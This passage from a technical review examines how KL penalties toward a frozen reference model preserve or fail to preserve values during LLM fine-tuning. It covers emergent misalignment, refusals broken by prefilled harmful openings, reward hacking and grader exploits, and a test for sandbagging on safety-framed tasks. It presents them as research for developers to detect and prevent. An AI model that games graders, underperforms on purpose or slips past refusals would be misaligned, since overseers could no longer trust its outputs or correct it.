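| WildChat | Abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| WildChat | Immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| WildChat | Progressive economic policy | +6 | +63 | +1 |
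| Alpaca | Abortion | +35 | +68 | +7 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | +37 | +26 | −2 |
| Alpaca | Progressive economic policy | +54 | +31 | +9 |

*Change in the probability of an opposing answer, in percentage points.*

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and in their tests, weakening the penalty did allow more drift. But this explanation fits only the WildChat results. From the Alpaca starting point, PPO moved stances by 35 to 54 points, while SimPO, which has no reference model, moved them least. The learning rate was also 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two methods, so comparing the methods doesn't isolate the effect of a reference model. The appendix lists identical changes for a Qwen model trained from Alpaca, so that model can't count as independent confirmation. The safest conclusion is that stances can change a great deal even with a reference model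 in the objective, if the data consistently rewards the change.

### Narrow harmful training that spreads

Emergent misalignment offers a harder test. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A developer can therefore keep the policy close to the reference model on the narrow training data and measure its values on other topics.

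Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They added a KL penalty toward the original, safe model, computed on the same harmful training examples. They asked the fine-tuned models 24 open-ended questions from outside the training domain, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For the smaller model trained on medical data, the penalty's effect grew with its weight.

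| Weight on the KL term | Misaligned answers, general questions (%) | Misaligned answers, medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| No penalty | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

At a penalty weight of 0.03, the model gave as much bad medical advice as it did without a penalty, but its misaligned answers to general questions fell by almost half. At 0.1, they fell by 92%, while bad medical advice fell by only 31%. The penalty must therefore have done more than slow all learning. This is some of the best evidence for the first view, because keeping the model close to the reference on medical prompts also protected its answers on other subjects. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern held across the four datasets. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty cut general misalignment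 by more than 90% for every dataset with the smaller model and by at least 86% with the larger one.

The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks depended on how far the task departed from what the model already did. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise that swaps the meanings of operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with swapped operators, whereas the model with the KL penalty never got above 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a beta of 0.1. With a beta of 1, it fell to 61%.

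Kaczér and colleagues got a better trade-off by mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned their answers much lower probability than the safe model did. For the smaller model trained on medical data, this kept general misalignment to 1.5% without reducing what the model learned from that data. The larger model still gave misaligned answers 7.9% of the time with this method, compared with 2.5% with the KL penalty.

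The protection a KL penalty gives may not last once the penalty is removed, though. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads after minimal further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues explain that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change in the weights than confining the bad behaviour to one subject, and that the result is more stable. So someone who releases a model that gives bad advice only about medicine can't assume that its good behaviour on general questions will last when others fine-tune it.

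Keeping the model close to its reference on a separate set of prompts tests how far the protection extends. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice and applied a KL penalty on about 300 unrelated examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The penalty was more effective than adding the same examples to the training data at preventing harmful behavior from spreading. The researchers suggest that adding the examples taught the model to imitate those texts, while the penalty made it keep its original probabilities on them.

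Their second experiment supports the opposing view. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems, some of which asked it to confirm a user's answer. The user's answer was always correct, so the model learned to agree, and it then confirmed wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong answers about divisors; examples about capital cities did not. The confidence intervals were wide, but Azarbal and colleagues also saw elsewhere that examples gave more protection when they were closer in meaning to the test questions.

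These experiments support a position between the two views. Protection extends beyond the prompts where a developer keeps the policy close to the reference model, but it weakens as prompts become less like those and can disappear with further training.

### Alignment after training on mathematics and code

Most developers don't train on harmful advice, so the effects of training on ordinary tasks matter more to them. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They tested 15 aspects of alignment before and after, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

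Supervised fine-tuning moved scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, about as often up as down. Averaging over aspects hid larger changes in individual subtests, which ranged from −68 to +43 points. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a reverse-KL penalty on the mathematics and programming examples. A score counted as shifted if a statistical test placed its change clearly outside a 5-point margin, and as equivalent if the test placed it clearly inside.

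| Beta | Shifted | Equivalent | Undetermined | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 |

A penalty on mathematics and code halved the average change on measures mostly unrelated to either subject. Some of that reduction may have come from the model learning less. The penalty also reversed improvements as well as damage. If the original model was sycophantic and training made it less so, a stronger penalty would tend to restore the sycophancy.

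Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed alignment scores much less, by 1.5 points on average. Elcock and colleagues included a KL term in the objective of every reinforcement-learning run, at a beta of only 0.005, so their results can't show whether that term caused the smaller change. They also trained each configuration only once. Shenfeld and colleagues saw less forgetting with reinforcement learning even without a KL penalty, which suggests that much of the difference has another cause.

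They also compared the models' internal activations on contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, for seven concepts including refusal and power-seeking, and measured how far apart the two groups were in the trained model relative to the original. Supervised fine-tuning often pushed the groups closer together. Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. A KL penalty partly restored the separation.

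Some test scores, such as those for sycophancy, got worse early in training and then partly recovered. Internal measurements showed that the models' representations kept moving further from the original during these recoveries. A model can therefore be different internally even when its score has returned to its old level, and a developer who tests only the final checkpoint might miss the change.

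### Preferences hidden in the training data

Data that looks harmless can also change a model's values. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher's outputs acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the outputs have no visible connection to that trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) instructed teacher models to love a particular animal and had them continue number sequences or solve mathematics problems. They removed every example that mentioned the animal, then trained students on the rest. In most experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, because earlier work had found reliable transfer only between models with the same starting weights.

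To block the transfer, they added a forward-KL penalty toward the student's original weights. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data (epochs), then declined steadily to zero. On mathematics data, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal as a favourite rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.9 with the penalty. Accuracy improved by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 22.2 with the penalty. Some models did worse than these averages. With the penalty, Gemma's preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points, and Llama's accuracy in mathematics improved by 7.3 points less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

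A second experiment tested style. The teacher solved problems in French, and the student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, later received questions in English.

| KL penalty | Answers in French, average during training (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First epoch only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Full in first epoch, then declining | 5.5 | 51.8 |
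| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last epoch only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

A penalty in the first epoch alone blocked nearly all of the French with little loss in mathematics, but the same penalty in the last epoch came too late. After the early penalty ended, the student trained on French answers for two more epochs without it, yet kept answering mostly in English. In Soligo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, misalignment spread soon after the penalty ended. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, and Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify why the early penalty worked.

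Animal preferences and choice of language are also very different from honesty or concern for users' safety. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment in the same way but couldn't do so reliably, so they couldn't test whether a KL penalty would block it. Their experiments therefore show that the penalty can preserve simple preferences and surface behaviour, but not whether it can stop hidden transfer of more serious traits.

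### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A reference model can only preserve a value that it has. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some chat models' refusals were closer to a habit of wording than to a value. The paper compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base versions on prewritten harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, which means safety training had mostly changed how answers began.

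Two further tests supported this. Making base Llama 2 start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2%, without any safety training. Starting a safety-trained model's answer with several tokens of a harmful one raised the rate from near zero to over 50%. Training had given the models little practice at recovering from such a start. Human-written training examples rarely contain an answer that begins to help with a crime and then refuses, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

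Fine-tuning could undo this kind of safety training quickly. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, which changed the opening tokens of its answers most. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates, 76% after four and 88% after six.

This limits how much protection a KL penalty toward such a model can provide. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, but continues a harmful answer that has already begun much as a base model would. A policy that always complies incurs a penalty of about 6.9 nats for its opening and almost none for the next 300 tokens of dangerous instructions. If the opening comes from another source, such as a user who can write the first words of the reply, the reference model's probabilities provide hardly any restraint.

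Later work has made refusals less dependent on their opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, and it better resisted attacks that supply a harmful opening. A developer who freezes a model trained this way therefore has more safety behavior to preserve.

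*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models may also retain more than their outputs suggest. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response and examined the model's internal state there. As the response got longer, harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at that marker. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the response. So even while a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state can still be used to tell that answer from a harmless one.

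### A procedure for testing the trained policy

Before training, the developer should save several of the snapshot's answers to each test question, along with the sampling settings. The questions should include topics that neither the training data nor the KL penalty covers, sorted roughly by their distance from the topics they do cover. For a model trained on medical advice, these might be nutrition, then personal finance, then requests to help deceive someone. If answers about nutrition match the snapshot's but answers about finance don't, the penalty has protected only nearby behaviour. The test should also include free-form tasks, because Elcock and colleagues measured aspects such as power-seeking with multiple-choice questions, and what a model picks from a list may differ from what it does.

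The next step is to present the same task in matched framings, which differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect how well the model does it. For example, a developer could describe the same coding tasks as safety research in one version and as capabilities research in the other. Suppose the policy completes 10% of the tasks when they are described as safety research and 16% when they are described as capabilities research. A developer who used only the safety framing would miss the difference, since a 10% completion rate could simply mean that the tasks were hard.

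With a snapshot available, the quantity to compute is the change in the gap:

$$G = (s_{\theta,A} - s_{\theta,B}) - (s_{\mathrm{ref},A} - s_{\mathrm{ref},B})$$

where $s$ is the average score and $A$ and $B$ are the two framings. If the policy has become better or worse at the task in general, both of its scores move together and $G$ stays near zero. If the snapshot scores 12% under both framings and the policy scores 10% and 16%, $G$ is −6 points. Small gaps need many items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 490 independent items per framing, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

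A comparison with the snapshot alone can mislead, because training on neutral data also changes a model. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the student's animal preferences fluctuated even when the teacher had no favourite, especially if the student already had a strong preference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) deals with this by pairing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. This helps distinguish a change in values from a general loss of ability. The paper also cites evidence that misalignment scores can change substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold, so rescoring a sample with a second judge is worthwhile.

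Evaluators should also break down results by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varied across questions, and that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A test set could therefore make a misaligned model look aligned if it consisted mostly of questions that the model still answers well after fine-tuning.

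Refusals need a separate test of whether they hold once a harmful answer has begun. The developer can supply the first 5, 20 or 50 tokens of such an answer and check whether the policy returns to refusing as often as the snapshot does. If both refuse equally often when they write their own openings, but the policy does so less often after a supplied one, training has preserved the wording of its refusals but weakened the disposition behind them.

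The last test is further fine-tuning. The developer trains copies of the policy and the reference model on the same data, without a KL penalty, and counts how many updates it takes to change each one's behaviour. If the reference model takes 60 updates and the policy only 6, the policy had become more fragile even though its answers looked the same. If both change after 6, the value was already fragile in the reference model, and keeping the policy close to that model could not have made the value robust.

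This test needs good and bad examples with responses of similar length, because otherwise it may measure how easily the policy learns to write shorter answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but that the effect came largely from a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

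## When the reference model's probabilities stop restraining the policy

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the frozen reference model, but that model only imitates the people whose writing it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to such an imitation while doing things those people would never do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that if the reward contains rare but enormous errors, a policy can earn a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Both results are mainly mathematical, and experiments have confirmed only parts of them.

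### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Suppose the staff of a help desk never read a customer's password aloud. A model trained on their transcripts can't rule out that they would, so it reads the password aloud in 1% of relevant calls. The forward KL from the staff to the model is only −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the standard of its training objective. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero reverse KL from the model but infinite reverse KL from the staff, because it sometimes does something they never do.

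Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample of this form that works however small the 1% becomes. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences put no limit on the third. Ordinary training makes the problem likely because it minimizes forward KL, which does little to stop a model from assigning probability to text people never write.

The problem would be easier if people could report their own probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that a student trained on text from a teacher and the teacher's probability for each token can get nearly as close to the teacher in reverse KL as the student's capacity allows. The proof assumes that every candidate student's probability for any sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the teacher's, which excludes students that produce sequences the teacher never produces. Human demonstrators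 supply only samples, so a developer can't use the samples to measure the policy's reverse KL or check the assumption.

A developer can avoid this gap by basing trust in the snapshot on tests instead of on the people behind it. The tests have to catch behaviours that the snapshot shows very rarely, because training can make those behaviours common.

### The cost of making a rare behaviour certain

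As the 2019 accident at OpenAI illustrated, a policy can make a behaviour certain with a KL divergence of only $\log(1/p)$ nats from the reference model, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability under that model. A limit of 10 nats lets the policy always produce a behaviour that the reference model shows once in about 22,000 responses, and a limit of 20 nats does the same for one shown once in 485 million. Making the behaviour frequent rather than certain takes less divergence. Raising a 1-in-22,000 behaviour to half of all responses takes 4.3 nats, and raising it to 1% takes only 0.04.

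Tests of the snapshot can easily miss behaviours this rare. A developer who samples 5,000 responses has an 80% chance of never seeing a 1-in-22,000 behaviour, and would need about 66,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The divergence may also come almost entirely from the start of a conversation. Suppose a reference model playing a teacher sends an empty message once in 1,000 turns. After one empty message, it sends another with probability 0.1, after two with probability 0.5, and after three or more almost always. A policy that is silent throughout diverges by 6.9 + 2.3 + 0.7 = 9.9 nats, whether the conversation has ten turns or a thousand. If every empty message had a probability of 0.001, ten of them would add up to 69 nats.

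A fixed beta doesn't solve this when reward accumulates over a conversation. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty for those 9.9 nats is about half a unit of reward. If silence adds an extra 0.01 of reward per turn, the total gain exceeds the penalty after 50 turns.

### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator would have this weakness in any sufficiently new situation. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical method that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more, and programs lose weight when they predict badly.

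1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people's actions.
2. Add an instruction to switch to a policy with nearly the maximum reward once some event $E$ has happened. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the new program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the old one.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
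4. When $E$ happens for the first time, programs with the added instruction therefore hold at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the total weight.
5. An agent that now switches to the high-reward policy diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats, counted over the rest of its life.

The published theorem states a looser limit, but its proof gives this one. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the limit is 13.9 nats. Most of the divergence occurs soon after the switch, because the agent's first few actions are evidence for the programs that predicted a switch. The imitator then assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing.

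The limit has no term for how safely the trusted people behaved or for the amount of training data. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened before, and it does so extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also imitate the reference model perfectly until such an event and still have its whole KL budget afterwards.

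The theorem rests on strong assumptions. No real model performs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. The limit is small only if there are short descriptions of the event, the reward function, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it by seizing control of its own reward signal. The theorem shows only that a low-KL, high-reward policy exists, not that a given training run would find it.

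### An experiment with a silent teacher

To look for the same pattern in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's replies. Mixtral, an open pretrained model, wrote the student's replies and was also the reference model. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the policy's reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

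The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed beta. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a beta large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a policy whose total KL over an episode could not exceed a budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

The trained teachers mostly stopped talking. An empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silence uses so few tokens that many more replies fit into an episode. With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit even more replies. Ten nats weren't enough for that switch, and the policy was silent less consistently. In both cases, much of the divergence came in the first few replies.

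GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the teacher with the larger KL budget. Untrained Mixtral counts as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Better (%) | More complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

When the researchers doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budget, empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average drift per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to Mixtral's. This is a good reason to limit total KL.

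Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who needs help. If they are right, the 10-nat policy had drifted more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't count such conversations.

The experiment had only six usable runs, and the researchers trained only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The reward was also badly designed, since it rewarded silence. The results show that a simple, repetitive behaviour can add little KL divergence and that training produces it. They don't confirm the theorem's further claim that high-reward strategies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Mixtral also had no chat or safety training. A chat model would probably assign a lower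 probability to an unresponsive teacher, which would increase the initial KL divergence, but it might still assign a high probability to continued silence once the silence had begun.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The silent teacher exploited an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues studied rewards that can be extremely large, and found that the result depends on how fast high scores become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

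$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(R > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Financial returns are a common example. A normal distribution has a light tail, because its extreme values become rare much faster.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. They construct such a policy by making scores above some threshold $t$ slightly more common, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of $t$. Suppose the policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t$, which raises the average reward by about 1 or more. The table shows the resulting KL divergence when the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light one).

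| Threshold | Policy's probability of exceeding it | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With a light-tailed reward distribution, the same gain in average reward requires a KL divergence of about one nat from the reference model, however high the threshold is. The required divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises if the tail is heavy. For example, a policy whose reward exceeds 10,000 once in 1,000 responses gains at least 10 units of average reward with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

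If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, almost none of this gain is real. The policy behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time, so its average quality can hardly change unless quality is heavy-tailed too. A heavy-tailed reward also means that no optimal policy exists at any $\beta$, because the closed-form solution's normalizing sum $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, is infinite.

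Training won't necessarily find a bad policy just because one exists. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed beta, reward and KL are more likely to rise together. They are more worried about methods that cap KL or adjust beta to hold it at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their informal model, a policy at its KL limit can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it gives up quality elsewhere to do so.

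### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Reward scores for ordinary text probably don't have the heavy tails that could make the reference model's probabilities stop restraining the policy, as far as anyone has measured. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. In a more realistic test, on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked normal.

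Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A policy that produced only the best-scoring one in 630,000 of the Llama model's own responses would diverge by the same amount and gain far more. A more powerful search might still find worse exploits.

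Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as their policies drifted, so at least one condition must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of quality. Suppose a reward model grades excellent and terrible answers accurately but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its errors average zero, yet the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that it overrated. This kind of dependence seems a more likely danger for today's reward models than heavy tails, and a low KL divergence doesn't rule it out.

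Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted.

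In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from flaws in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues fed the policy's token IDs directly into a reward model with a different tokenizer, so the policy could earn high scores with nonsense. The outcome under a KL penalty was similar, with an independent score rising at first and then falling.

Their remedy is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence of some order $\alpha$ above 1:

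$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a rare response with a huge ratio counts for much more. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, KL is 0.013 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that Rényi divergence limits the possible gain in reward even for a broad family of heavy tails. In both experiments, the independent score levelled off instead of collapsing. But both used a beta of 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL when $\alpha$ exceeds 1, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

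A simpler remedy is to limit the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses as its reward the estimated probability that a response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses can add at most 0.001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues warn that limits can do harm where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid enormous losses. Limits wouldn't have helped with the silent teacher, whose reward for each reply was already between 0 and 1.

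### Tighter penalties, other distances and a cautious imitator

Strengthening the KL penalty to address either problem often blocks useful learning too. On coding tasks, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained without a penalty exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A strong reverse-KL penalty suppressed the exploit but held accuracy to within 3 points of the untrained model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties for moving away from a known safe policy and often found no strength that stopped reward hacking while allowing real improvement.

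A penalty can preserve reward hacking that training would have reduced. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), hacking became less common during training, but raising the penalty coefficient beta to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The stronger penalty kept the policy close to the base model's mix of honest and dishonest answers that the grader accepted.

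Total variation distance, the largest difference between two models' probabilities for any set of outcomes, would be a worse choice than KL. With a limit of 0.05, a policy could move 5% of its probability to something the reference model never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation of them. A finite KL divergence at least rules out behaviour to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

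Cohen and colleagues therefore keep KL regularization but change the reference model. Their pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any model of the trusted person that is still plausible given the data.

| | Answer | Ask a question | Read out the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
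| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.70, and the remaining 0.30 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If an accurate model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so any limit on the first also limits the second. In the example, a policy that ever read out the password would have an infinite divergence.

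Requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might leave out the same possibility. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic instead. Policies trained with that reward model did better without a KL penalty, while policies trained with an ordinary one did much better with the penalty.

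In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, readers objected that restricting an AI to what people might do makes it less useful for tasks people can't do. One said it can make sense to reward curing malaria even if some of the steps look nothing like human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method would lose some performance.

### Warning signs during training

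In the Mixtral experiment, the clearest sign that the reference model had stopped restraining the policy was the timing of the divergence. A developer can plot the running total of the log-ratios over each conversation. If the total climbs steeply at the start and then stays flat while the policy keeps doing something odd, the frozen copy now gives the odd behaviour about the same probability as the policy does, so the penalty no longer discourages it.

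A flat stretch alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since healthy training can also change only a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with their base model on competition mathematics. One trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, had almost the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 83% of positions, and another trained with a more restrictive method did at over 98%.

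A developer can tell the two cases apart by cutting a conversation off after several of the policy's turns and letting the frozen copy continue it. If the copy continues the strange behaviour but almost never starts it from the original prompt, the policy has probably found a way to avoid most of the penalty.

It also helps to look at the tokens where the policy diverged from the base model. *Rebellious Student* (2026) finds positions where the two models' predictions differ strongly and counts how often the policy's new top token had a probability below one in 1,000 under the base model. A rising count could reflect useful exploration, so someone has to read the examples. Shorter responses, more empty replies and text that compresses unusually well are signs of the kind of simplification that GPT-3.5 detected in the silent teachers.

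When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the distribution of rewards is more informative than KL. A developer can recompute each batch's average reward without its top 1% of responses. If most of the recent improvement disappears, a few responses with extreme scores are driving training, and those are the ones to read first.

None of these checks would reveal a policy that imitates the reference model except in unprecedented situations, because its KL is zero and its behaviour is normal until one occurs. The developer has to create new situations, with unfamiliar tools, much longer conversations or sudden changes in the task, and measure total KL and behaviour there.

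## Using a frozen copy as the judge of later outputs

When the frozen copy is the judge, the policy can drift far without losing reward, as long as the copy still scores its answers highly. How much this protects depends on how often the copy gives bad answers high scores and on whether training makes those answers more common.

### Fixed, self-updating and retrained judges

The judge can instead change during training. In self-judging, the current policy grades its own answers, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. A developer can also train a separate judge on new comparisons as the policy improves.

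In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an influential early example of self-judging, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and score them. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model judged the next round. They hoped that a better model would also be a better judge. In *J-Zero* (2026), Chu, Jeon and colleagues warn that training a judge on its own scores can also reinforce its biases.

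The main advantage of freezing the judge is a stable target. A developer can measure the judge's errors before training, and the same answer gets the same score at step 10 and step 1,000. The policy also can't get more reward by making the judge more lenient, which is possible when the same weights serve as both policy and judge.

The main disadvantage is that the judge's mistakes stay fixed too, so the policy has the whole run to learn to exploit them. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, makes obvious mistakes on 40% and subtle mistakes on the other 40%. The judge accepts 96% of the correct answers, 35% of the obvious mistakes and 95% of the subtle ones, so 71% of all answers pass. If the policy learns only to turn its obvious mistakes into subtle ones, the pass rate rises to 95% while accuracy stays at 20%.

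### Does updating the judge help?

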